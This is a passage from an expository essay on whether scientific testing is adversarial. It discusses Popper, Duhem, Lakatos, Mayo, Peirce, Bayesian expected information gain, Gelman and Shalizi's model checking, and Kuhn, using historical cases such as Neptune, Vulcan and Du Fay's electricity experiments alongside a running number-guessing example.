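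This captures much of what Popper meant by sincerity without anyone having to know the inspectors' motives. It also explains why the claim about the water at Fukushima has not passed a test, since the eclipse photographs would have looked the same however radioactive that water was.

### Strong inference

Popper and Mayo explain what makes a single test a good one. The biophysicist John Platt was interested in what to do every day. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why some sciences move so much faster than others, and thought the main reason was that their members apply these steps to every problem:

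1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Split what remains into finer hypotheses and start again.

Platt compared this to climbing a tree, with an experiment deciding which branch to take at each fork. Trying 6 and then 60 in the number box is a small tree of this kind. His best examples came from molecular biology. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA has two strands. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl later labelled DNA with isotopes of different density to find out whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides, and showed that they separate. The physicist Leo Szilard upset some of the audience at a 1958 conference by saying that there were only about five ways in which cells could make proteins, not fifty, and that a few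 experiments would distinguish them.

In a passage reproduced in *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016), Platt recommended asking what experiment could disprove a proposed theory and what hypothesis a described experiment disproves. He suggested that people could put these questions to themselves as well as to others.

Platt said there is no faster way of exploring the unknown, but that holds only if the list of alternatives includes the right one and the experiments are clean. His evidence is also thin, because he chose the examples himself and admitted that one could find crucial experiments in every field. Molecular biology may have moved fast partly because its problems were unusually easy to divide into a few alternatives. Critics have since accused him of idealising the fields he admired.

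Platt did see a social problem with refutation, though. If two scientists hold different hypotheses, at least one of them has to lose, and he thought this left scientists with a choice between being soft-headed and being disputatious. He wanted as much refutation as possible with as little personal rivalry as possible, so he recommended Chamberlin's method of holding several hypotheses at once.

### Duhem's objection

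All this assumes that an experiment can refute a hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that it can't, at least not on its own. Every prediction from a hypothesis H also rests on auxiliary assumptions, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on, so a failed prediction supports only this reasoning:

- If H, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and the rest are all true, we will observe P.
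- We do not observe P.
- So at least one of H, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and the rest is false.

In the number box, a player could check the typing and the display in a minute, but in physics the auxiliary assumptions include whole theories. Reading a thermometer relies on a theory of how liquids expand, and using a telescope relies on optics. Testing those theories separately takes more instruments, and so more assumptions.

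One of Duhem's examples was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. If light consisted of particles that water attracts, as Newton's followers believed, it should travel faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted a whole system of assumptions about the particles and how water acts on them, and that a determined physicist might have kept the particles by changing another assumption. Nor had Foucault proved that light is a wave, since nobody could list every possible theory of light. Duhem had more support than he knew, because Einstein had already proposed in 1905 that light comes in particle-like packets, though they behave quite differently from Newton's particles.

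If Duhem is right, the asymmetry between proof and refutation is much less useful than it looks, because logic alone can never refute a hypothesis. A scientist who reports a black swan has assumed that the bird is a swan and that nobody has painted it, and must decide whether to give up one of these assumptions or the hypothesis that all swans are white.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century, and Urbain Le Verrier led the response both times. By the 1840s Uranus was clearly straying from the path that Newton's laws implied. Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept Newton's laws and gave up the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of all the large planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope where Le Verrier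 had told him to look and found Neptune within one degree of the spot.

That was a very severe test by Popper's formula. Suppose that before the search another planet could have been anywhere along the band of sky in which planets move. The stretch within one degree of the predicted spot is 2/360 of that band, so the probability of finding a planet there by luck was at most 1/180. The severity was at least 180, compared with 4 for trying 12 in the number box.

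A book review at Fourmilab explains that if Mercury were the only planet, orbiting a spherical Sun, the point where it comes closest to the Sun would stay fixed in space. The other planets make this point move slowly forward. In 1859 Le Verrier added up their effects and found that the point was moving about 38 arcseconds a century faster than they could explain (the modern figure is 43, and an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the proposed planet was named Vulcan.

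Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* remarks that the case for Vulcan seemed too strong for observation to overturn. Astronomers searched for decades, and a few reported sightings that nobody could repeat. Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing in the planet. Photographs of eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed that nothing near the Sun was big enough to cause the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number.

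Before astronomers searched for the planets by telescope, they had no reason to prefer the Neptune hypothesis to the Vulcan one. Both kept Newton's laws, added a planet and calculated where it should be. If anything, the Vulcan hypothesis was better supported, because the same approach had just worked for Neptune. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* quotes the astronomer Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi as saying that in such cases it is never clear whether to change the auxiliary assumptions or the theory itself.

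Another option was to change the theory slightly. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, which would account for Mercury's orbit. The change would also make the Moon's closest point to the Earth advance about 140 arcseconds more per century, and by 1903 astronomers knew the Moon's orbit well enough to rule this out.

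### Popper's reply

Popper accepted Duhem's logic and wrote that often only the investigator's instinct suggests which part of the system to change. He noted that the best part to change may be one nobody had thought to question, as when Einstein changed the idea of simultaneity.

His rule against rescuing theories still let scientists add an auxiliary assumption, but only if it made the system more open to refutation. They could propose an unseen planet at a stated place, because anyone can look for it, but not an undetectable influence that happens to push Uranus the right way. Greg Mayer (2012) makes a similar point about Neptune, adding that Galle's observation did not depend on whether Newton's laws were true.

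The rule excludes the worst evasions, but it can be hard to apply. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the suggestion by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that objects shrink in the direction they move. They had introduced it to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. Popper said in 1934 that the suggestion had no testable consequences of its own, but he later conceded that it did, after the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum corrected him.

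The rule also rightly treats Vulcan and Neptune alike, since both were testable, but it gives no guidance on what to do once the search for Vulcan has failed. Popper said that scientists generally regard a well-tested refutation as final. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was real and repeatable, so by that standard Newton's theory seems to have been refuted well before 1915. Popper could accept this, since a refuted theory can still be a useful approximation and the refutation was a reason to look for a better one. But most astronomers didn't regard the theory as refuted, and they were not obviously being unreasonable.

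### Lakatos's revision

Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's in London, built his account around cases like this. In a story he invented, a planet strays from its Newtonian path, and a physicist explains this by proposing a second planet, too small to see. When a bigger telescope doesn't reveal it, he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite doesn't detect the cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Success at any stage would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, but nobody treats the failures as refuting it.

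Lakatos concluded that an experiment alone cannot refute a theory. In his view, a theory is refuted only when there is a better one, which must explain what the old theory explained and also predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true. He thought of a test as a fight between at least two rival theories and an experiment.

Lakatos judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of one theory at a time. A programme has a hard core that its members won't give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to successful new predictions, such as the existence of Neptune, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. Newton's programme couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, but it had no better rival until general relativity in 1915, which explained the orbit and also predicted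 how far starlight bends.

Lakatos's account fits what astronomers did much better than Popper's rules do, and it explains why keeping Newton's laws for all those years was sensible. But Lakatos sets no deadline for giving up a programme, and some programmes recover after a long time. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms are multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him for a century, until chemists found that it is a mixture of atoms of about 35 and 37. So we can say that the search for Vulcan was degenerating, but mostly with hindsight.

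Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, tries to quantify the same idea. He treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one package and asks how probable each package made the data. Adding Neptune made the motion of Uranus far more probable under Newton's laws, while adding Vulcan helped very little once the failed searches were part of the data. Costa thinks this resolves Duhem's problem. It gives a principled way to compare packages, but someone still has to think of the winning one, and nobody had thought of general relativity in 1900. Costa also credits Popper with the view that a theory is refuted only when a better rival exists. Popper expected scientists to have another hypothesis "up our sleeves" in most cases, but he didn't make it a condition of refutation.

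### Mayo's reply

Mayo answers Duhem by breaking a big test into small ones, each of which checks a possible source of error. She splits the 1919 eclipse test into two questions. Did the starlight bend by more than 0.87 arcseconds, the value derived from Newton's theory? If so, was the Sun's gravity responsible, or could something else have caused the shift?

The first question is like the one about the cooling water. The astronomers compared photographs taken during the eclipse with photographs of the same stars at night, when the Sun was elsewhere, so that many instrument faults would cancel out. The photographs from the island of Príncipe gave a shift of 1.61 arcseconds with a standard error of about 0.45. That is 1.64 standard errors above 0.87, so "the shift exceeds 0.87" passes with a severity of about 0.95. A telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 with a much smaller error. Einstein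 predicted 1.75.

A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to Newton's value. The astronomers blamed the Sun's heat for distorting its mirror and set the result aside. This illustrates Duhem's point well, since they blamed an auxiliary assumption after seeing an awkward result. But they also had separate evidence of a fault, because the stars in those photographs were visibly blurred. Astronomers remeasured the plates with modern equipment in 1979 and got about 1.55.

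This approach also explains why the search for Vulcan ended when it did. Failing to see a small planet in the Sun's glare is weak evidence against it, because astronomers would probably have missed it even if it existed. The eclipse photographs were a severe test because a large enough planet would very probably have shown up in them.

Of the three replies, Mayo's comes closest to answering Duhem, because it shows how scientists can find out which assumption failed instead of merely agreeing how to behave. But the severity of 0.95 assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that no fault affected all the photographs in the same way. Those assumptions need tests too, and at some point scientists stop checking because they judge the remaining doubts too small to matter. The method also works best on limited claims. "The light bent by more than 0.87 arcseconds" passed a severe test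 in 1919. It is much harder to say how likely general relativity would have been to fail if it were false, because it could be false in so many ways, and in some of them light would bend by the same amount.

### Refutable hypotheses and people who try to refute them

Popper separated falsifiability from falsification, and the case that the scientific method is inherently adversarial depends on this distinction. A hypothesis is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, as "powers of two" rules out a yes for 12. This is a logical property that the hypothesis would have even if nobody ever used the box, so there is nothing adversarial about it.

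Trying to falsify a hypothesis is the adversarial part, and it is a policy that people can follow or not. Someone can hold a highly falsifiable hypothesis and never test it, or test it while hoping very much that it passes.

Popper thought that science needs more than the logical property. Because a theory can always be rescued, he said, its statements alone don't show whether it is refutable. It depends on how its supporters treat it. If they explain away every failure, as he thought the followers of Marx had done, their theory is no longer open to refutation, even if it once was. So science needs a policy of some kind, at least a commitment not to cheat when the result is bad.

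But keeping that commitment requires much less than trying to refute something. Le Verrier wanted Galle to find a planet, and Galle was looking for one. Neither was trying to refute Newton or the prediction. Their search was still one of the most severe tests in the history of astronomy, because the planet could easily not have been there.

If "attempt" in Popper's slogan refers to what the tester is trying to do, then Galle's search was not a genuine test, which is absurd. If it means only that the hypothesis ran a real risk of failing, the slogan is very plausible, but then a test need not be adversarial in the sense of aiming to refute. Popper could still recommend that aim on practical grounds, since people who want a hypothesis to survive tend to pick easy tests. Psychologists can study whether people do better when they look for refutations. Such practical grounds would make adversarial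 testing good advice, but not part of what a test is.

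## The view that a test is a way to learn, whatever the result

Astronomers learned a great deal from Galle's search for Neptune, though it refuted nothing. Many philosophers and statisticians think testing normally works this way. They see a test as a question, and a good question will probably teach us something whatever the answer. Sometimes the answer refutes a hypothesis, but the tester doesn't have to aim for that.

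### Peirce and twenty questions

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) divided inquiry into three stages. In abduction, we start from a surprising fact and guess a hypothesis that would explain it. In deduction, we work out what else we should observe if the guess is right. In induction, we test those consequences by experiment. *Maximum Fidelity* (Kinkhabwala, 2018) quotes a passage in which Peirce says that induction starts from a theory and measures how far the theory agrees with fact.

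Peirce thought that a guess commits us to nothing. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he said that abduction only puts a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". There are many guesses to try, and testing them takes a lot of work. Disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, he wrote in a passage from 1901, which a blog reprints as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013). So he thought economy should decide what to test first. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the scientist should start with the quick one, even if it is much less likely. He made an exception for extreme cases, and said he would have no time for a man who claimed to turn lead into gold.

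Peirce compared good testing to the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions. If each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, twenty questions can pick out one thing among 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. Peirce reckoned that there are fewer than a million individual things that everybody knows well, so a skilful questioner should always win. A player who asks "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" and then "Is it the Moon?" will have almost every guess refuted and learn almost nothing from each refutation.

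Peirce thought that physicists could have saved half a century on the nature of light by asking small questions in this way, first whether a ray is the same all along its length, and then whether it is the same on all its sides. The second question would have led them to discover polarization much sooner.

The game works because the possibilities are limited and both players know roughly what they are. Peirce admitted that in physics the possibilities can be infinite. He thought we have to hope that people guess well enough to reach the right hypothesis in a finite number of tries.

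### How an answer should change beliefs

Peirce's game shows which questions are good, but not how much to believe afterwards. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, does this. For two hypotheses A and B, it says:

odds of A against B after a result = odds before × p(result, given A) / p(result, given B)

Suppose the number box has a faulty display that gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The player thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "powers of two", tries 6 and gets a yes. The probability of a yes is 0.9 if the rule is "even numbers" and 0.1 if it is "powers of two", so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of "even numbers". If the player tries 6 again and the faults are independent, a second yes raises the odds to 81 to 1, and a no returns them to 1 to 1.

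If the display never makes mistakes, one yes for 6 reduces the probability of "powers of two" to zero. Refutation is therefore an extreme case of Bayes' rule. Agreement also counts, to the extent that rival hypotheses made the result less probable. A yes for 32 counts heavily against "numbers up to 20" but doesn't change the odds between the other three rules. Popper's complaint that agreement came too easily to Adler's theory fits this too. (Many Bayesians also derive a preference for simplicity from the rule.)

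Popper was closer to this view than his writing suggests. His severity ratio is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis when the result it predicts occurs. When the player tried 12 and got the answer "no", the severity was 4, and the probability of "powers of two" rose from 1/4 to 1. Popper rejected this reading because he thought universal laws had a probability of zero, which multiplying by the severity cannot raise.

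Peirce also refused to assign probabilities to laws, saying we could do so only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries" and we could draw a sample of them from a bag. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis (Part I)* (2013) reports that he asked what the prior probability could be that matter is made of atoms. Most Bayesians reply that they mean degrees of belief, not proportions of universes. This makes such probabilities meaningful, but people who start with different beliefs may disagree about which test is best.

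### The likeliest refuter may not be the best question

Bayesians can measure how good a question is before anyone asks it. First they need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for hypotheses with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on is

H = p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/p<sub>2</sub>) + …

Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

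Suppose the four rules for the number box are equally likely, the display is reliable, and the player, whose favourite is "even numbers", tries 22. Only "even numbers" gives a yes for 22, so the probability of refuting it is 0.75. A no leaves three rules, with an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. A yes identifies the rule, so the entropy is zero. The average entropy after the test is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits. The initial entropy is 2 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

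The player could also try 6. The answer is yes under both "even numbers" and "numbers up to 20", so the probability of refuting the favourite is only 0.5. But either answer leaves two rules and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

| Number tried | Chance of refuting "even numbers" | Rules left after yes | Rules left after no | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
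| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 12 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 bits |

The number most likely to refute the favourite hypothesis is not the most informative one. A player who starts with 6 can always find the rule with one more try, whereas a player who starts with 22 needs 2.25 tries on average. The number 12 is as informative as 22, although it is only a third as likely to refute "even numbers".

The best test depends on what the player wants to know. If the player only wants to know whether the rule is "even numbers", 22 is the best number to try because either answer settles the question, whereas a yes for 6 leaves "numbers up to 20" possible. In general, if a hypothesis makes definite predictions and we only want to know whether it is true, the test most likely to refute it is always the most informative. Popper's advice is right in that case, but it goes wrong when we want to know which of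 several hypotheses is true.

The best test also depends on the player's starting beliefs. If the player gives "powers of two" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other rules 0.1, the best number to try is 12, even though "powers of two" will probably pass that test. The expected gain from 12 is 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 for 6.

### Looking for a yes can be the way to get a refutation

The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that someone can try to refute a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a yes, although people often assume that this requires cases where it predicts a no. They distinguished positive tests, which examine cases where the hypothesis predicts that a property will be present, from negative tests, which examine cases where it predicts that the property will be absent. Trying 22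 is a positive test of the hypothesis "even numbers".

Psychologists had criticised people for relying on positive tests, largely because of an experiment by Peter Wason in which such tests could never reveal the mistake most people made. Klayman and Ha pointed out that whether a positive test can reveal a mistake depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the truth. In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are what sells its products. A positive test is to run a television commercial, and a negative test is to advertise in some other way. The table covers the five possible kinds of overlap (the radio case is added here).

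| What really works | Can a positive test refute the belief? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual medium | No, every television commercial works | Yes, a magazine advertisement works |
| Only prime-time television | Yes, a daytime commercial fails | No, everything else fails as predicted |
| Anything funny | Yes, a serious commercial fails | Yes, a funny radio advertisement works |
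| Only radio | Yes, every commercial fails | Yes, a radio advertisement works |
| Television and nothing else | No | No |

Wason's experiment was like the first row. In the second row, only positive tests can refute the belief, so someone who tried only negative tests would never discover the mistake.

The manufacturer doesn't know which row applies. But Klayman and Ha showed that a rough idea of how common the property is can be enough to choose a test. Let t be the share of cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

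chance that a positive test refutes / chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − t) / t

For example, suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about its causes picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. A positive test examines one of these 100 people, 40% of whom are healthy. A negative test examines one of the other 9,900, of whom only 40, or about 0.4%, are ill. The hypothesis is wrong about 40 people in each group, but a positive test is 99 times as likely to find one of them.

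Positive tests are therefore better for finding refutations when the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as have the property. Klayman and Ha thought that most real hypotheses concern rare things. One of their examples was which stars have planets, based on an estimate of one star in three. Astronomers now think most stars have planets, which makes negative tests better for that example.

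The choice of test also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An employer who worries most about hiring incompetent people should check on those who seemed competent, which is a positive test. A doctor who worries most about missing cases of a dangerous infection should re-examine people who tested negative.

Klayman and Ha also worked out how much a test should change someone's belief in a hypothesis on average. If results are reliable, the average change is 2 × (chance of refutation) × (probability of the hypothesis). For "even numbers" and 22, this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. Half of it comes from the likely but small drop from 0.25 to 0, and half from the unlikely but large rise from 0.25 to 1. Passing and failing always contribute equally to the average change, so someone who learns only from refutations misses half of what they could expect to learn from a test.

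If results are unreliable, one has to subtract the chance that the hypothesis would fail even if it were the best possible. If a display showed "no" for every number, trying 22 would be certain to "refute" the hypothesis of even numbers, but the player would learn nothing.

### What if every hypothesis is wrong?

All these calculations take a list of hypotheses for granted. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that this is a serious gap. Bayes' rule moves probability between the hypotheses on the list, so it can't show that they are all wrong. They say they have never seen a list in social science that included the exact truth.

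Suppose the number box accepts the multiples of 4 up to 50, which is not one of the player's four rules. The player assumes the display is wrong one time in ten, though it makes no mistakes, and tries all 97 remaining numbers. "Powers of two" gets 11 numbers wrong, "multiples of 4" gets 13 wrong, and the other two rules do much worse. Each extra wrong number divides a rule's odds by 9, so "powers of two" beats "multiples of 4" by 81 to 1. The player ends up about 99% sure of a false rule. The player can't tell from the four probabilities that all the rules are false, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever happens.

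Shalizi proved a general result of this kind. Under fairly mild conditions, the probability of a model θ after n observations is roughly

p(θ) × e<sup>−n(d(θ) − d*)</sup>

where p(θ) is its starting probability, d(θ) measures how badly it predicts each observation, and d* is the lowest value of d on the list. As data accumulate, the probability collects on the model or models that predict best, however badly they do it.

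One could add "none of the above" to the list, but would then have to specify how probable it makes each result. If the player takes it to mean that every set of numbers is equally likely, "powers of two" is still favored over it by more than 100 trillion to one.

Gelman and Shalizi's solution is to check the model from outside:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new data sets of the same size.
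3. Compare them with the real data, preferably on a graph.
4. If the real data look different, work out how, and change the model.

The number box gave 11 wrong answers, about as many as a faulty display would produce. But eight of them are for 12, 20, 24, 28, 36, 40, 44 and 48, which are all the multiples of 4 from 12 to 48 except the powers of two. Independent faults would hit all eight about once in 100 million times. That figure overstates the evidence because the player noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers, but the pattern is still a very good reason to doubt the list.

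Gelman worked this way in his own research on American voters. His first model assumed that richer people were more likely to vote Republican, and that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs comparing the fitted model with the survey data showed that the two didn't match. When he and his colleagues let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

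This sounds like Popper's view, and *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's position "falsificationist Bayesianism". But Gelman and Shalizi already know that their models are false and want to find out how. Gelman explains in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that researchers doing ordinary hypothesis testing try to reject a hypothesis they dislike, while those doing model checking look for faults in a model they like so that they can improve it.

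### The Bayesian reply

The psychologist Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checking is essential but thinks it should end with Bayes' rule. In his example, he generated 50 data points from a slight upward curve and fitted a straight line to them. After noticing the curve on a graph, he defined a measure of curvature and compared its value in the original data with its values in simulated data. The simulated value was at least as high 11.6% of the time, so this check would not have rejected the straight line. But when he fitted a larger model that allowed for a curve and for outliers, the coefficient for the curve was clearly above zero (about 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26).

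Kruschke also pointed out that analysts who want to reject a model can keep trying measures until one leads to rejection, while those who like the model can stop at the first that doesn't.

In the number box, the equivalent is to add "multiples of 4 up to 50" to the list. It fits every result, so by Bayes' rule its odds against "powers of two" rise by a factor of 9<sup>11</sup>, or about 31 billion. Even if the player had thought it a million times less probable at the start, it would now be about 31,000 times more probable.

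This is a good reply about what to do once someone has thought of the new rule, and Gelman and Shalizi also recommend expanding the model. But the reply doesn't explain how the player could have known from Bayes' rule to look for one. Kruschke suggests that this search may be Bayesian too, since some psychologists think the mind sees patterns by weighing a vast stock of possible ones. That might be true, but the problem would remain, because the mind would still miss any pattern outside that stock.

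A reader made a similar argument on Gelman's blog. He suggested that saying a model fits badly means guessing that a much more probable model would be easy to find, so checking is a shortcut for a Bayesian calculation. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* (2013), Gelman replied that this might be a fruitful way to see it, but that he doesn't do the calculation. He distrusts the probabilities of whole models because they can depend on choices that otherwise hardly matter. For example, suppose a model includes the assumption, made before seeing the data, that some quantity is probably within about 100 of zero, and the data then show that it is very close to 3. Changing the 100 to 1,000 would barely affect the estimate but would make the model about ten times less probable compared with its rivals.

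*The humble Bayesian* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2013) also accepts the criticism of Bayesians who only compare the models on their list, but defends model checking from a fully Bayesian perspective. So the two sides largely agree about what statisticians should do. They disagree about whether finding a misfit is itself a Bayesian inference, and Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right that it isn't, at least until someone has proposed an alternative model.

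### What is left of the disagreement with Popper

Popper and the Bayesians still disagree about whether passing tests makes a hypothesis more probable. The Bayesians have the better answer for someone who has to act on a hypothesis, such as an engineer choosing a formula for a bridge. Gelman and Shalizi partly side with Popper, because they don't trust the probabilities of whole models. Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, welcomes their approach as a kind of error-statistical Bayesianism, meaning that it judges a model by checks that could have exposed its errors, as her severity criterion requires.

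They also disagree about the tester's aim. Expected information gain depends on the hypotheses, their probabilities and the test, so two people who agree about these will calculate the same value even if one hopes to refute a hypothesis and the other hopes to save it. On this view, tests are not inherently adversarial.

Refuting something isn't necessarily adversarial either. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, Gelman describes researchers who reject a hypothesis they never believed, for example that an effect is exactly zero, and then treat this as support for their own theory. He gives the example of the psychologist Daryl Bem, who gathered data against the hypothesis that there is no extrasensory perception. Bem's own hypothesis, that it exists, was never at risk of being refuted. Gelman thinks most researchers alternate between this approach and real attempts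 to refute their own ideas, and that vague hypotheses may need this approach before anyone can test them properly.

Popper's advice has one advantage over expected information gain, because of the gap that Gelman and Shalizi found. Under all four rules, the answer for 99 is no, so if the display is reliable, the expected gain from trying it is zero, and a player who always picks the most informative number will never try it. But if the box also accepts odd numbers above 90, the only way to find out is to try a number like 99. The player could set aside some probability for rules that aren't on the list, but would then have to decide how those rules treat 99. A player trying to refute the whole list has a reason to try 99 without deciding that first.

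## The view that science works by exploration and cooperation

A player who tries 99 to see what happens isn't testing any particular rule. Some historians and philosophers think that a lot of science is like this, and that in most of the rest scientists take their main theories for granted. Others accept that scientists criticise one another but think that the critics are usually helping. If the first group is right, adversarial testing is a small part of science, and if the second is right, "adversarial" is a misleading name for a kind of cooperation.

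### Puzzles that test the scientist

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, compared his views with Popper's at a colloquium in London in 1965. His paper, *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Kuhn agreed that scientists test hypotheses all the time, but said these are usually small. A chemist might guess that a sample contains the salt of a rare earth, or a biologist might guess that some rats got fat because of one ingredient in their diet. If the guess fails, the scientist tries another. Scientists don't test the accepted theories of their field, because they need those theories to define the problem and to recognise a solution. Kuhn called this "normal science" and thought it made up the overwhelming majority of basic research.

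Suppose players have solved hundreds of number boxes, and every box so far has accepted the multiples of some number. A player with a new box guesses "multiples of 6" and tries 12, but the box rejects it. This refutes the guess, but nobody doubts that the box accepts the multiples of some number. If the player never finds that number, colleagues will blame the player rather than the theory. Kuhn wrote that such a failure impugns "only his own ability not the corpus of current science".

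Kuhn thought that tests of an accepted theory, such as the 1919 eclipse observations, were very rare. On his account, scientists turn to them when a rival theory has appeared, or in a crisis, when the best people in a field have failed so often that their colleagues start to blame the theory. Mercury's orbit fits this account well, since most astronomers treated it as an unsolved puzzle until Einstein offered a rival theory.

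Popper admired the early Greek philosophers for their critical discussions and thought such discussion was the only workable way to expand knowledge. Kuhn replied that endless debate about fundamentals is typical of philosophy, and that a field becomes a science when its members stop debating them.

Kuhn argued for this by comparing astrology with astronomy. Popper held that astrologers made their predictions too vague to refute, but Kuhn pointed out that many of their predictions plainly failed, and that they admitted it. They blamed poor astronomical tables and uncertain times of birth, which were reasonable excuses, similar to those doctors and weather forecasters still make. According to Kuhn, astrology's real problem was that a failed horoscope had too many possible causes for anyone to learn from it, whereas an astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or adjust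 the model of the planet's motion.

This is a good argument that refutable predictions aren't enough to make a science. It doesn't show that scientists are right to leave their theories unchallenged. Popper agreed that normal scientists exist, but thought they had been badly taught.

Kuhn's scientists eventually overturn theories without meaning to. The philosopher Michael Strevens explains how in *Unearthing the Scientific Method*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). Experiments are mostly tedious, and people put years into them only if they are sure the question matters. The Gravity Probe B project, which began in 1964 and reported to NASA in 2008, had to detect changes of about a hundred-thousandth of a degree per year in the orientation of a satellite's gyroscopes. If any of several physical assumptions had been wrong, the measurements would have been worthless. Scientists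 who trust a theory enough to do such work will also measure precisely enough to find out where it fails.

Strevens adds that sociologists and historians have found little evidence for Popper's critical spirit, but also little for Kuhn's view that everyone in a field obeys one set of rules. Kuhn also made a more modest claim, that scientists mostly test their own guesses and take the larger theory for granted. That claim doesn't depend on everyone obeying the same rules, and it seems hard to deny.

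### Du Fay's two electricities

Some experiments don't test even a small guess. The historian Friedrich Steinle calls them exploratory. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) opens with the remark that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are. Electricity was a new field when Charles Du Fay began to study it in the 1730s.

At the time, people recognised electricity by one effect, which was that a rubbed glass tube attracted small things nearby, such as scraps of gold leaf. A few people had also reported repulsion, but others couldn't reproduce it and suspected that the objects were really moving towards something else. Everyone took electricity to be a single thing.

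Du Fay first asked which materials could become electric. Since 1600, naturalists had kept lists of those that could and those that couldn't. He warmed and dried everything he could get hold of more thoroughly than others had, then rubbed it, and found that one material after another on the second list could become electric. In *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay* (1733) he reported that all bodies could become electric in this way, except metals and things that were soft or fluid.

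Repulsion was harder. Du Fay varied how he electrified the objects and how strongly, their size and material, what they rested on, how far apart they were and what else was nearby. Most of the results were confusing, but he found one regularity. The tube attracted a piece of gold leaf until the leaf became electric itself, and then repelled it. He could keep a leaf floating above the tube this way for a while.

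While a leaf floated in the air, Du Fay brought a third electrified object near it. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a kind of resin, attracted it. Du Fay wrote that this disconcerted him prodigiously. He tried many more materials, found that they fell into two groups, and proposed that there were two electricities, "vitreous" (from glass) and "resinous". Objects with the same kind repel each other, and objects with different kinds attract. This explained all his muddled results. We still use the distinction, but call the two kinds positive and negative.

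Nobody could have set out to test this idea beforehand, because nobody had thought of it. For the same reason, a calculation of expected information gain would not have led Du Fay to the copal. He said that "Chance has thrown in my way another Principle". The idea was then accepted with hardly any debate, rather than by surviving attacks, and six years later a leading textbook presented it as a lesson from experience.

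Popper thought a theorist has to ask a definite question before an experimenter can answer it. Du Fay's result with copal did refute the assumption that electricity was a single thing, as a follower of Popper might point out. But Du Fay wasn't trying to refute that assumption, and may not have noticed he was making it.

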